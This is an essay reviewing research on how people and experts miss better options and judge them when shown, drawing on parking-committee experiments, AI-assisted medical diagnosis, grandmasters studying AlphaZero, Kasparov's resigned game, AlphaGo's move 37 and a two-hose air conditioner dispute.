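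Seeing examples made students in the same experiment miss more objectives. Those who began with four sample objectives later recognized 10.8 that they had missed, compared with 7.9 in the unaided group. Memory researchers have found a similar effect, in which seeing part of a list makes the rest harder to recall. Reviewers who first read the alternatives the decision maker considered might have the same difficulty, though the experiment didn't test this.

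### From objectives to options

A short journey is an objective, and the night train is an option. *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* (Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch, 2013) defines an option as a mental representation of an action that someone is considering but hasn't yet decided on. A goal need not be an action. By this definition, the train was never an option for the traveller, because she didn't think of it. That describes her thinking reasonably well, but a reviewer also needs a word for the actions she could have taken.

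Results about objectives may still be relevant to options, because each can bring the other to mind. A traveller who remembers that she wants a good night's sleep may think of a sleeper train. Siebert and Keeney (2015), in *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives*, extended the research to alternatives by using objectives as prompts. If objectives do prompt alternatives, forgetting an objective can lead a decision maker both to compare the known options badly and to miss others that would have served it.

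The Oklahoma experiments measured directly how many options people miss. Gettys and his colleagues asked students to imagine they were student representatives on the university's parking committee and to write down, with no time limit, every solution to the parking shortage they could think of. The researchers pooled the answers, and other people rated how useful each action would be. Gettys, Pliske and colleagues later published this work in a journal as *An evaluation of human act generation performance* (1987).

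A typical student listed about 11 actions. Two or three of them were good, meaning they scored above 45 on a scale where the best action scored 100. Together, the students listed 25 good actions. Only 7% of the students thought of the top-rated action, improving the trolley and local transit services. A high-rise parking garage, rated second, occurred to 63%, but the student newspaper was giving that idea a lot of publicity.

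How much the students' omissions mattered depends on how many actions the university could take. If it could combine actions, every good one missing from a list is a loss, and Gettys scored the lists on roughly that basis. But if it could take only one, a student who had listed the garage, which scored 77.5, had missed at most one better action, the transit improvements. The regret from missing them would be 22.5 points, no matter how many lesser ideas the student had also left out. Counting missing options can therefore greatly overstate how many better options someone missed.

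Payment made little difference. In a follow-up experiment, one group could earn up to a dollar per action, depending on quality, a second group earned 50 cents for every action, and a third received no incentive. The group paid for quantity did somewhat better than the others, but the differences weren't significant, and all three groups produced only two or three good actions per person. Perhaps payment failed where the warning worked because it gave people a reason to search but no indication that there was much left to find. But the two experiments also differed in other ways. For example, the researchers offered the money before people wrote their lists and gave the warning afterwards.

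The students in the payment experiment also estimated how many good solutions they had failed to list. The median estimates for the three groups were between 2.5 and 3, but the true number was over 20. Gettys compares this lack of awareness to high blood pressure, which patients can have without knowing it, and describes people as "fat and happy" about their lists.

Most of these students correctly thought that something good was missing, though they misjudged how much. But if people think something good is missing from every list, that belief doesn't help a reviewer tell a good list from a bad one.

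*Ability and Expertise in Act Generation* (Engelmann and Gettys, 1983) provides a small test of whether such estimates distinguish good lists from bad ones. Twelve graduate students in psychology and 12 undergraduates were asked how a Canadian student with no money and no permission to work could get by in Oklahoma. The graduate students listed 213 actions in total and the undergraduates 127. The graduate students' lists were also more varied, covering an average of 5.0 broad kinds of solution compared with 3.2. Yet the median estimate of how many reasonable actions were missing from their lists was 4 among the graduate students and 5 among the undergraduates. With only 12 people in each group, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that people's estimates of how much they have missed hardly depend on how much they actually missed.

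Engelmann and Gettys attribute the graduates' better lists to divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different ideas. They measured it by asking for alternative uses of everyday objects, and the graduates' median score was nearly twice as high. But the graduates had already taken part in a long experiment on listing actions, so practice may have contributed. In that experiment, they did about equally well on a problem about their own department. This suggests that knowing the subject added little, though the researchers consider the question unsettled.

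### Noticing gaps in someone else's list

The people in these experiments mostly judged how complete their own lists were, whereas a reviewer judges someone else's. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) came closer to the reviewer's situation. Its fault tree, a branching diagram of the ways something can go wrong, showed why a car might fail to start. The main branches covered causes such as the battery and the fuel system, and a final branch covered "all other problems". People estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch.

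The researchers showed other people a pruned tree, with several of the main branches removed. The missing causes now belonged under "all other problems", so the estimate for that branch should have risen. In one comparison, it should have gone from about 8% to 47%, but it rose to only 14%. People had noticed less than a fifth of what was missing, and they divided most of the missing share among the branches they could still see.

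This experiment resembles detection because nobody named the missing causes. However, the items were causes, not options, and people estimated a share instead of answering yes or no. Their estimates may also have been reasonable, since someone who receives a diagram from an expert can fairly assume that it includes the main causes. But reviewers may trust a careful-looking decision in the same way, and so miss the same kind of gap.

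Gettys describes related experiments in which people judged how likely it was that a set of possible explanations included the true one. They were usually overconfident, but less so if they first tried to think of more explanations or if a computer showed them some. Car mechanics were also overconfident when they listed possible faults in a car, and their lists were incomplete, so experience didn't remove the problem.

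Gettys concludes that one failure of memory produces both the short list and the belief that it is nearly complete. People judge how much is missing by what else comes to mind, and the options they failed to list don't come to mind. This is essentially the two-step model, in which detection fails because generation fails. The evidence is indirect, since the experimenters didn't measure whether people could generate and detect the same missing item. But the model can explain why people react so little to pruned branches and why they so badly underestimate how much they have missed.

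If people miss options because those options don't come to mind, asking more people should help. In one of the Oklahoma experiments, people saw which classes a student had taken and listed majors the student might have. One person's list had a 34% chance of including the right major. The chance rose to 43% when four people discussed the problem, and to 54% when the researchers pooled the lists of four people who had worked separately. So two reviewers may notice more alternatives if they each write down their own before they talk. Even pooled lists leave large gaps, though, since the best possible list would have reached 91%.

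### Whether longer lists lead to better choices

A longer list of options improves a decision only if the decision maker can pick out the best one. Del Missier, Visentini and Mäntylä (2015), in *Option generation in decision making*, tested both listing and choosing with 141 students. The students had six minutes for each of three problems: easing parking in a city center, raising money for a children's charity and saving energy at home. They listed as many options as they could and then chose the one they considered best. Trained raters scored the quality of every option from 1 to 7.

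Students who listed more options tended to have a better best option for fundraising (correlation 0.27) and energy saving (0.31), but not for parking (0.05). Some improvement is expected simply because the best of ten ideas is usually better than the best of five. For parking and fundraising, longer lists also had a slightly lower average quality after the researchers controlled for the quality of the best option.

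Longer lists did not lead to clearly better choices. The correlation between the number of options listed and the quality of the one chosen was −0.01 for parking, 0.08 for fundraising and 0.14 for energy saving, and none of these was significant.

One reason is that students often didn't choose the option on their list that the raters scored highest. If they always had, the quality of the chosen option would have correlated perfectly with that of the best one. The actual correlations were between 0.21 and 0.36. The students may have judged badly, or they may have cared about different things from the raters, who didn't agree perfectly with each other either. In either case, comparing the options was far from automatic, even though the students had just written them all. For open-ended problems like these, *r* may be well below the 0.9 in the earlier arithmetic example.

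Listing options and choosing among them also seem to require different abilities. Del Missier and colleagues found that students who could think of many uses for objects such as a brick or a tire listed more options in all three problems. Tests of memory, reasoning and attention predicted little about how many options students listed. In another task, students had to apply a stated rule, such as choosing by the most important feature, to a table of DVD players. The tests of memory, reasoning and attention, together with measures of verbal fluency, explained about 37% of the variation in scores on this task, while the test of uses explained less than 1%.

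The test of uses is itself a timed listing task, which could explain some of its success. But the researchers also gave students timed tests of listing animals, fruits or words beginning with a certain letter, and these predicted much less. An organization that chooses reviewers for their skill at comparing given options may therefore end up with people who are no better than average at thinking of missing ones.

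## Experiments in which experts were shown the better option

Students often failed to choose the best option on their own lists, but they were amateurs. Several experiments have tested experts by giving them the better option, usually without telling them which one it was. These experiments come close to measuring *r*, the chance that a judge recognizes a better option once someone supplies it. In the most direct measurement, doctors accepted a correct suggestion about two-thirds of the time. Some of the world's best chess players considered the better move and rejected it.

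### Doctors with a list of possible diagnoses

A *differential diagnosis* is a list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, tested whether a language model could improve doctors' lists. They took 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and recruited 20 American doctors of internal medicine. Two doctors read each case, and each first wrote a list of three to ten diagnoses without help. One then revised their list using internet searches and reference works, while the other could also question AMIE, a model Google had trained for medical reasoning. A specialist who had read the full case checked whether each list included the correct diagnosis.

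| Who made the list | Correct diagnosis on the list | Correct diagnosis ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without help | 33.6% | 15.9% |
| Doctors with search | 44.5% | 24.3% |
| Doctors with AMIE | 51.8% | 25.2% |
| AMIE alone | 59.1% | 29.2% |

The first row averages the two groups of doctors. The underlying counts imply that the AMIE group started at 31% and the search group at 36%, so AMIE added about 21 percentage points and search added about 8.

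McDuff and colleagues don't report how often doctors passed over a correct suggestion from AMIE. AMIE alone listed the correct diagnosis in 177 cases, and the doctors who used it did so in about 156. If AMIE gave the doctors the same lists it produced alone, they left out at least about 21 correct diagnoses that it had offered. The lists may have differed, because the doctors could ask AMIE their own follow-up questions.

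The share of correct suggestions that doctors accepted depends on how many were new to them. Doctors in the AMIE group had the correct diagnosis on 94 of their first lists and added it to another 73 later. If AMIE also listed all of those 94 diagnoses, it offered a new correct diagnosis in 83 cases, and the doctors accepted at most 88% of them. If AMIE's correct diagnoses overlapped with the doctors' only by chance, it offered a new one in about 122 cases, and the doctors accepted at most 60%. The overlap was probably greater than chance, since some cases are easier for everyone, so the maximum is probably between 60% and 88%.

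A doctor can add a diagnosis to a list of up to ten without thinking it the most likely, so first choices are a stricter test. Doctors' first choices were hardly more accurate with AMIE than with search. When the correct diagnosis was on their list, they ranked it first 49% of the time with AMIE, compared with 47% without help. AMIE therefore seems to have raised *g*, by bringing more correct diagnoses to mind, without making doctors much better at choosing among them. But the added diagnoses were probably harder to judge, so doctors could have become slightly better at picking out the right one even though the percentage barely changed.

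McDuff and colleagues interviewed five of the doctors and concluded that they tended to stick to their first lists. The doctors also had good reason to be selective. At least nine of every ten diagnoses AMIE listed were wrong, and in about 40% of cases all ten were. Choosing from a list of ten is much harder than judging one good option, as when the traveller's friend hears only about the night train.

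Older software helped less than AMIE. Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999) asked 216 physicians and medical students to list possible diagnoses for nine hard cases each, first alone and then with one of two programs (*Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*). The share of lists that included the correct diagnosis rose from 39.5% to 45.4%, as 232 lists gained it and 117 lost it. With AMIE, 73 lists gained it and 11 lost it.

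The comparison doesn't show that doctors have become better at recognizing good suggestions, because the older programs may have made fewer good ones. Also, Friedman's participants could list at most six diagnoses, so they might have had to drop one to add another, while McDuff's could list ten.

A more specialized program had a larger effect. In *Evidence-based decision support for pediatric rheumatology reduces diagnostic errors*, 26 clinicians used software for childhood rheumatic diseases, and the share of lists that omitted the correct diagnosis fell from 28% to 15%. The clinicians could consult textbooks and the internet from the start, so the software improved on their own searches.

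### Late suggestions and persuasive citations

In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues, 2014), 297 family doctors in England diagnosed nine simulated patients, asking for information until they were ready to decide. One group had no help. A second group began each case by reading a list of possible diagnoses, which had 17 entries on average and always included the correct one. A third group gave a diagnosis first and then saw the entries that the information they had gathered hadn't ruled out.

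The unaided doctors were right 63% of the time, those who saw the list early 69%, and those who saw it late 65%. Only the early group's improvement over the unaided group was statistically significant. Kostopoulou and colleagues suggest that doctors who have settled on an explanation become less open to alternatives. But the early and late groups were only four points apart, and the researchers didn't test that difference, so the evidence that timing matters is suggestive at best.

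If timing matters, it matters for reviewers, who usually see the decision before they hear of any alternative. But they may be less attached to the decision than the person who made it.

Even the early group misdiagnosed 31% of patients after reading the name of the correct disease. The researchers had designed each case so that a more common condition explained some of the symptoms. For example, a patient with ovarian cancer could seem to have irritable bowel syndrome. The list reminded doctors of both conditions but gave them no reason to choose one over the other.

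Doctors also have to detect when they need suggestions. Kostopoulou and colleagues describe an earlier trial in which junior doctors could consult a diagnostic program whenever they wanted but did so only about 2% of the time.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) comes closest to measuring *r* directly. Forty-six physicians answered questions about cases, first without help and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician adopted the model's answer 64.3% of the time. Physicians who were right when the model was wrong kept their answer 64.6% of the time.

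These results suggest an *r* of about 0.64, compared with 0.9 in the earlier arithmetic example. If *g* stays at 0.4, the chance of detecting a missed option falls from 0.36 to about 0.26. The second percentage means that physicians gave up a correct answer about a third of the time when the model contradicted it.

Citations strongly affected which answers the physicians accepted. When the model's answer came with a citation, physicians who were wrong adopted a correct answer 77% of the time, compared with 34% when there was no citation. But physicians who were right resisted an incorrect answer only 35% of the time when it had a citation, compared with 92% when it didn't. Physicians were 26 percentage points more likely to give up a wrong answer for a right one than a right answer for a wrong one when there were no citations, but only 12 points more likely when there were.

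So citations made the physicians more willing to change their minds but no better at knowing when they should. They had some reason to rely on citations, since the percentages imply that about 70% of the correct answers in these disagreements had one, compared with about half of the incorrect answers. But a physician still has to find out whether the source supports the diagnosis and applies to the patient, so a citation is not a certificate in the sense used in complexity theory.

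Experts can also trust a good adviser too little. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without an AI model. The model's help more than doubled the odds of a correct diagnosis. Pathologists who saw its answer were still wrong in 8.3% of readings, compared with 2.3% for the model alone, so in at least 6% of readings a pathologist gave a wrong diagnosis after seeing the correct one. Copying the model every time would have reduced their errors, but they would have been deciding whether to trust the model rather than evaluating each diagnosis.

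### Grandmasters and AlphaZero's moves

Chess engines evaluate moves far more reliably than people, so researchers can check whether an expert has turned down a better move. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) used this to test whether four grandmasters, all of whom had held world championship titles, could learn ideas from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself.

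Schut and colleagues first looked for ideas that people might not know. AlphaZero represents each position as a long list of numbers, and they defined a "concept" as a pattern in those numbers. To find one, they compared the sequence of moves AlphaZero preferred with worse sequences it had considered, and looked for a simple pattern that was consistently stronger or weaker in the preferred sequence.

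The researchers kept one of these patterns for teaching only if examples of it improved the play of an earlier version of AlphaZero on new positions, and if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than games between people. About 98% of the patterns failed these tests. For each remaining pattern, the researchers picked positions in which AlphaZero's best move relied on it.

The grandmasters first chose a move in each of 12 to 16 positions, which covered three or four concepts. They then saw the same positions with AlphaZero's move and the continuation it expected, and commented on them. Finally, they chose moves in new positions that involved the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts at any stage.

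The four players together chose AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 positions (25%) before the lesson and in 24 of 51 (47%) after it. The player who improved most went from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, and the player who improved least went from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

In the middle phase, the players didn't choose moves, so the experiment did not measure how often they recognized AlphaZero's move as better. Their comments were mostly admiring. One player called an idea "very nice" but "quite hard to spot". However, the players knew that the moves came from a much stronger player and could see the analysis behind them. A fairer test of recognition would have shown them AlphaZero's move and their own without saying which was which.

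One position shows why a better move can look pointless. The grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it further, to attack a knight, and brought it back to the grandmaster's square after Black pushed a pawn to drive it away. The bishop ends up on the same square, but the pawn's advance weakens the defenses around Black's king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. The same sacrifice loses if the pawn hasn't moved. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster agreed that provoking the pawn was clever.

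The last phase provides the strongest evidence about recognition. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) report in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the paper, that the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a different one. In those cases the players had thought of the better option but failed to recognize that it was better.

In one such case, White was behind in material and AlphaZero advanced a pawn on the edge of the board. The grandmaster considered this move but rejected it because Black could reply with a rook move that tried to keep the extra material. AlphaZero's search included the same reply, but it evaluated the resulting position differently. It rated the rook as badly placed, and its plan was to keep advancing the pawn to weaken Black's other pawns.

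This grandmaster had already studied examples of the same concept, which involved accepting a loss of material for space, and had even found AlphaZero's move in one of them in the first phase. Schut and colleagues think the concept may be inherently difficult and take more examples to learn. They also suggest that players who have learned a concept may still fall back on familiar strategies.

Some disagreements came from different assumptions about the opponent rather than a failure to recognize the better move. In one drawn position, AlphaZero chose a move that forced the draw immediately. A grandmaster called it "practically definitely a wrong move", because other moves also led to a draw but gave a human opponent chances to go wrong. AlphaZero's calculations assume an opponent as strong as itself, so it didn't favor those moves. The scoring counted any move other than AlphaZero's as a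 mistake, including some that may have been better against people.

The rise from 25% to 47% suggests that experts can learn from examples to see the value of moves they would otherwise overlook or reject. But the experiment had only four participants and no comparison group that studied other positions. The positions in the last phase may have been easier, although the researchers assigned them at random. The players may also have learned just to look for surprising moves, which would raise *g* even if they had learned no particular concept. Schut and colleagues consider this explanation less likely for players who look for surprising moves all the time, and describe their result as a proof of concept.

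### Hindsight and obvious inventions

People who recognize a better option are still prone to hindsight bias, which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated in 1975. He gave people an account of a historical event, told some of them which outcome had occurred, and asked how likely each of several outcomes had been. Those he told gave that outcome a higher probability than the rest did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know.

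An invention qualifies for a patent only if it would not have been obvious, at the time, to someone with ordinary skill in the field. Jurors and judges have to decide this after they have seen the invention. In *Patently Non-Obvious*, Mandel (2006) tested how seeing the invention affects this judgment. He gave mock jurors problems that fictitious inventions had solved, but told only some of the jurors what the invention was. Those who knew were far more likely to say that a solution would have been obvious.

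According to Mandel, hindsight distorted these decisions more than it distorts other legal judgments, and instructions that explicitly warned jurors about it didn't help. *Should Obviousness in Patent Cases be Bifurcated to Avoid Hindsight Bias?* (2006), a post on a patent law blog, contrasts this with mock trials in commercial cases, where the bias fell significantly when the defense lawyer told jurors that the other side wanted them to act as "Monday morning quarterbacks", people who criticize a football team's decisions the day after the game. The same approach did not work in a patent case.

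Mock jurors aren't experts, and real patent trials include expert witnesses and much more evidence. But the experiment separates the claim that one option is better than another from the claim that someone should have thought of it, which a reviewer can easily confuse. The night train is four hours faster whether or not anyone could have been expected to think of it. Whether the traveler should have thought of it depends on how easily a competent person in her position could have done so.

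In the two-step model, the second claim is about the decision maker's *g*. The friend may overestimate *g* because he recognized the train so easily. Hindsight bias can therefore make him unfair to the traveller even if he is right about which journey is better.

Giving the original problem to people who haven't seen the answer is a more reliable way to judge the second claim. In the Oklahoma parking experiment, far more students thought of a high-rise garage than of improving transit services, although the raters preferred transit. A committee that overlooked the garage would therefore deserve more criticism than one that overlooked transit. McDuff's doctors, working without help, listed the correct diagnosis in only a third of cases, so missing one of those diagnoses is poor evidence of carelessness.

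Mandel favored a similar solution for patent trials, in which jurors would decide whether an invention was obvious before they learned what it was. Where that isn't possible, a reviewer can look for evidence from before the decision. *Patently Non-Obvious II* examined a legal test that required a "suggestion, teaching, or motivation", meaning something that would have led a skilled person to the invention. For the traveller, an advertisement for the night train on the page where she booked her flight would count, but a timetable in a language she couldn't read would not.

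### Quick checks and missing concepts

A better option is easy to recognize when the judge can quickly check it against a standard they already accept, such as journey time. In medicine, a good check often exists but isn't yet available. The *New England Journal of Medicine* cases typically ended with a diagnosis confirmed by pathology, but McDuff's doctors didn't see the decisive biopsy results and had to judge how well each disease fitted the same incomplete evidence. A doctor in that position may reject a correct suggestion, then accept it when the laboratory results arrive, without having learned anything new about medicine.

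The grandmasters had a different problem, which was judging the position at the end of AlphaZero's analysis. They could see the whole board and, in the middle phase, the analysis too, but it usually ended in a position that was only slightly better for one side. A player who values an extra pawn more than space can follow every move and still disagree about how good the final position is. More analysis may not resolve the disagreement, because the player needs a different sense of what makes a position good.

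A missing concept also makes the better option harder to think of. A player who undervalues space is unlikely to consider giving up material for it and likely to reject the idea when someone else suggests it. Leike's proposal to have a language model point out possible bugs works best when a quick test can show whether each one is real. A reviewer who lacks the relevant concept would also need the assistant to teach it, and even after their lesson, the grandmasters chose a different move from AlphaZero's more than half the time.

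## Recorded cases from chess, Go and a household purchase

In the experiments on experts, someone knew the better option before anyone had to judge it. Outside the laboratory, someone has to find it first and then convince other people. In three well-documented cases, comparing the options was much harder than comparing a flight with a night train. Garry Kasparov resigned a chess game that he could probably have drawn, professional Go players mistook a celebrated move for a blunder, and a group of technically minded people couldn't agree on how much a cardboard tube improved an air conditioner.

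### The game Kasparov resigned

In May 1997 Kasparov, then world chess champion, played a six-game match in New York against Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer. He resigned the second game after Deep Blue's 45th move, which left his queen under attack. The natural reply was to exchange queens, but The Spectator (1997) explained that this was hopeless because White would get a far-advanced pawn and Black would lose at least a piece to it.

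Black had another move. In chess notation, where Q, R, B and K stand for queen, rook, bishop and king and "+" means check, it runs:

45...Qe3 46.Qxd6 Re8

Black moves his queen towards White's king and lets White take a bishop. White's queen then attacks Black's rook, so Black moves the rook to safety while his queen still threatens White's remaining bishop. If White retreats that bishop with 47.Bf3, Black keeps checking the king (47...Qc1+ 48.Kf2 Qd2+ 49.Kg1 Qc1+ 50.Kh2 Qf4+) and White can't escape, so the game is a draw by *perpetual check*.

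The Independent reported that the draw came to light only some hours after the game. Another user in henri5's forum thread, *Did Kasparov resign too early vs Deep Blue?*, recounts that Frederic Friedel of the chess software company ChessBase found what he believed was a sure draw. The next day, Friedel showed it to Kasparov's trainer, Yuri Dokhoian, and they told Kasparov over lunch.

The idea still had to work against everything White could try. One computer suggested 47.h4, which gives the king a new escape square. According to The Independent, Black then loses if he takes the bishop but draws with the pawn move 47...h5. The Spectator also gave a draw, but with Black taking the bishop, in a line that runs past move 55 and lets White capture Black's rook.

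Later computer analysis found a line that is harder for Black to meet, 47.Qd7+ Re7 48.Qc6, which gives White at least practical winning chances. henri5 reported that Deep Fritz 12, a program more than a decade newer than Deep Blue, still found a perpetual check for Black in its main line. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* calls the position only "possibly drawn". These analyses make a draw likely but don't prove it.

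Comparing 45...Qe3 with resigning takes no analysis, because resigning scores zero and no other move can score less. Showing that the move was worth half a point, however, took a lot of work. A reviewer could correctly object to every resignation on the same grounds, but the advice would be useless in the many positions that really are lost.

The resignation also made the missed draw harder to detect. If Kasparov had played on, he and everyone watching would have had to look for a move. Once he resigned, the obvious explanation was that his position was lost. The Independent wrote that this was probably the first time in his life that he had resigned a drawn game. If so, anyone who assumed a position was lost because he had resigned it had been right every time until then.

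It is unclear from the record which step of the two-step model failed. Kasparov may never have considered 45...Qe3, or he may have considered it, seen that it lost a bishop, and missed the quiet rook move that follows, which The Spectator identifies as the key to the draw. His morale may have mattered too. Earlier in the game, Deep Blue had chosen a slower plan over an attacking queen move, which The Independent describes as demoralising, and a discouraged player may stop searching sooner.

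Deep Blue won the match 3½–2½, so a draw in game two would have made it 3–3 if the other games had gone the same way. But the Chess Programming Wiki says Kasparov never recovered from the shock of that game, so a draw might have changed the later results too.

### Move 37

On March 10, 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the second game of its match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles in Go. Go players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory. On its 37th move, the game saw AlphaGo place a stone on the fifth row from the edge, a move that human players traditionally strongly discourage at that stage. Envisioning's *Move 37* says that professional commentators at first assumed it was a mistake. Lee left the room, then spent about 15 minutes on his reply.

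One of AlphaGo's networks was trained on thousands of expert games to predict which moves people would play. It estimated the probability that a human would play this move at about 1 in 10,000. A second network predicted the winner from a given position, and AlphaGo combined both networks with a search through possible continuations. AlphaGo had also played thousands of games against versions of itself, so it could learn to choose moves that were rare in the human games.

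The figure of 1 in 10,000 is a network's prediction of the chance that a player would choose the move, not a count of what professionals did when given the position. It corresponds to *g* × *r* and not to *g* alone, because a player can think of a move and dismiss it. For example, if one player in ten would have thought of the move, only one in a thousand of those would have played it.

The commentators' reaction suggests that *r* was low as well as *g*. They doubted the move even though it was already on the board and they didn't have to think of it themselves. If Lee had been playing AlphaGo's side and had chosen an ordinary move, they would hardly have criticized him for missing this one.

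Bailey recalls in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that the commentators were shocked at first but soon called the move "beautiful" and "creative". Google DeepMind quotes Lee as saying that, until he saw the move, he had thought AlphaGo was a machine that merely calculated probabilities. The European champion Fan Hui also found the move beautiful and said that he had never seen a person play it. According to Neuron Makers, Fan had lost to AlphaGo 5–0 the previous autumn and had since played hundreds of games against it. He may have learned to value its moves much as the grandmasters later learned from AlphaZero's. But DeepMind had hired him to help test the program, and he gave his account after the event.

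AlphaGo's win is weaker evidence for move 37 than it seems, because AlphaGo might also have won with a conventional move. People may have praised such a strange move partly because AlphaGo won. A proper test would have a strong program play out the position before move 37 many times with each candidate move.

If the move was as good as people now believe, the commentators were wrong when they first judged it a mistake. They relied on their knowledge of what good players do, which is usually a reliable way to identify mistakes. Google observed after the match that AlphaGo can find moves that people "have been trained not to play". A reviewer with the same training will tend to object when a player makes such a move, and won't tend to notice when a player misses one.

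### One hose or two

The argument about portable air conditioners began when John Wentworth sorted Amazon's air conditioners by customer rating. One of the first results, he writes in *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds*, was a portable unit that averaged 4.7 stars out of 5 but had only one hose, which he considered a major flaw. A single-hose unit takes in air from the room, cools some of it, and uses the rest to carry heat out of the window. Warmer air then leaks in to replace the air that left. A second hose avoids this by bringing in outdoor air to carry the heat away.

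Somebody who feels cold air coming out of the machine has no particular reason to think about warm air seeping in under the door. Paul Christiano, who took the other side of the argument, estimated the damage with a simple formula:

share of cooling lost = (outdoor − indoor) / (exhaust − indoor)

The denominator measures the heat that each unit of exhaust air carries out, and the numerator measures the heat that the replacement air brings in. If the room is at 80°F and the exhaust is at 120°F, the air conditioner loses 10/40, or 25%, of its cooling on a 90°F day, but only 3/40, or 7.5%, on an 83°F day. This matters to buyers who rely on the official efficiency rating because, as Wentworth notes in *Preregistration*, 80% of the rating's weight is on conditions where indoor and outdoor temperatures differ by only 3°F.

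Wentworth tested the question on his own one-hose air conditioner by building a second hose out of cardboard. He predicted beforehand that two hoses would make the gap between outdoor and indoor temperature at least 50% larger, and most likely about 100%. Christiano, in a comment on Wentworth's post, expected a one-hose unit to lose 25–30% when cooling from 90°F to 80°F, which makes the gap with two hoses 33–43% larger.

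Both were wrong. On a day when it was mostly 85–88°F outside, the second hose widened the gap from 20.6°F to 22.7°F with the fan on low and from 18.7°F to 22.2°F with it on high. However, the room was 13.1°F cooler than outdoors even with the air conditioner off, so much of the gap had nothing to do with the machine. The size of the improvement therefore depends on what one compares the room with:

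| Measure of cooling | Gain from second hose, low fan | Gain from second hose, high fan |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between outdoors and indoors, as announced in advance | 10% | 19% |
| The same gap, minus the gap with the unit off | about 30% | about 60% |
| Indoor temperature compared with the unit off | not given | about 100% |

Wentworth preferred the last measure, on which one hose cooled the room by 2.6°F and two hoses by 5.1°F. In *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion*, he warned readers to be suspicious of this measure because he had chosen it after seeing the data. A commenter pointed out that he had run the unit-off test in the evening, when it was cooler outside. Wentworth agreed that this was a problem, and the middle row allows for it. Another commenter said that a building takes about a day to adjust to a change in temperature, so each test should have lasted longer than that.

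Christiano kept his 25–30% figure for typical use, then raised it to 35–40% after a discussion of humidity. He also said that Wentworth had exaggerated and had misunderstood both what buyers want and what a second hose costs. Wentworth put the cost at $20 at most, on a machine that sells for $300–500. More practical commenters replied that a two-hose unit may also need another fan and extra internal ducting, which add noise and bulk. In a recent laboratory review, the *Whynter Elite ARC-122DS Air Conditioner Review*, a two-hose model with better specifications performed about as well as a rival from another brand. The machines differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the hose, though buyers compare whole machines.

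Even with both options named and thermometers all over the room, people couldn't agree on how big the improvement was or whether it was worth having. But generating the alternative required no invention, because shops already sold two-hose units. According to Wentworth, buyers lacked a reason to look for one.

He inferred this from the high ratings, without surveying buyers. One commenter knew about two-hose units but bought a one-hose unit because it was cheaper and had only one hose to reconnect each day. Another searched a large Dutch retailer, found that only 3 of 694 models had two hoses, and concluded that the market met people's needs in a country with few hot days. But the retailer would also stock these models if its customers had never noticed the difference.

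Christiano's own estimate in the dispute contained two errors. A commenter pointed out that the extra air leaking into a house is less than the air leaving through the hose, which roughly halves the loss. Christiano had missed this and at first wondered how it could be relevant. He came to accept it and thought he would have found it himself within a few hours, which he connected to his view that verification is easier than generation. The episode is a fair example of that view. But he had also assumed too high an exhaust temperature, and the two errors happened to cancel out. A reviewer who compared his original and corrected estimates would have found no difference and no reason to suspect that he had missed anything.

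### A checkable answer and the problem of memorable cases

Mathematicians sometimes have a quick way to settle the matter, which the chess analysts, Go commentators and air conditioner owners lacked. The *invariant subspace problem* concerns bounded linear operators on a Hilbert space, which are, roughly, well-behaved rules for moving the points of an infinite-dimensional space. It asks whether every such rule keeps some smaller flat part of the space, other than the zero point, within itself. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) recounts how two mathematicians announced in 2013 that the answer was yes, then withdrew their proof after a gap was found within days. Enflo's *On the Invariant Subspace Problem in Hilbert Spaces* (2023) also argued that the answer was yes. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic published a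 five-page counterexample by its model Claude, which proves that the answer is no. The proof is also written in Lean, a language in which a computer accepts a theorem only if every step of its proof follows from earlier ones. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes how three separate checking programs accepted the proof within four days. The audit also confirmed that the theorem in Lean was the one mathematicians had been asking about, which still needed a separate check. People had failed for decades to find a counterexample, but a machine could check the proof of this one. The counterexample also implies that Enflo's argument contains an error, though it doesn't show where.

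A single case can refute a general claim. The first reactions to move 37, for example, count against the claim that experts always recognize a better move when they see it. Wentworth's conclusion from his example is much harder to justify because it is about frequency. He argues that products with serious, unnoticed flaws can't be very rare, or he and Christiano wouldn't have found one.

Suppose that only 1 product in 100 has such a flaw. Someone who has examined 300 products has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of having found at least one. That person will remember the air conditioner and forget the 297 or so products that were fine. Wentworth started from a product that had already struck him as bad, so finding its flaw is weaker evidence that such flaws are common than finding one among a few products picked at random.

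The other cases came to be recorded in a similar way. People analyzed Kasparov's final position for years because he was the world champion and had lost to a machine. When two club players agree that a drawn position is lost, usually nobody checks. To find out how often players resign too early, a researcher would have to run a strong engine on the final positions of a random sample of resigned games.

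A missed option is recorded only after somebody has found it and persuaded others that it was better. Even a large collection of such cases would therefore leave out the most important misses, which are the options that nobody found and those that someone proposed but everyone wrongly rejected. This makes missed options look easier to find and recognize than they are.

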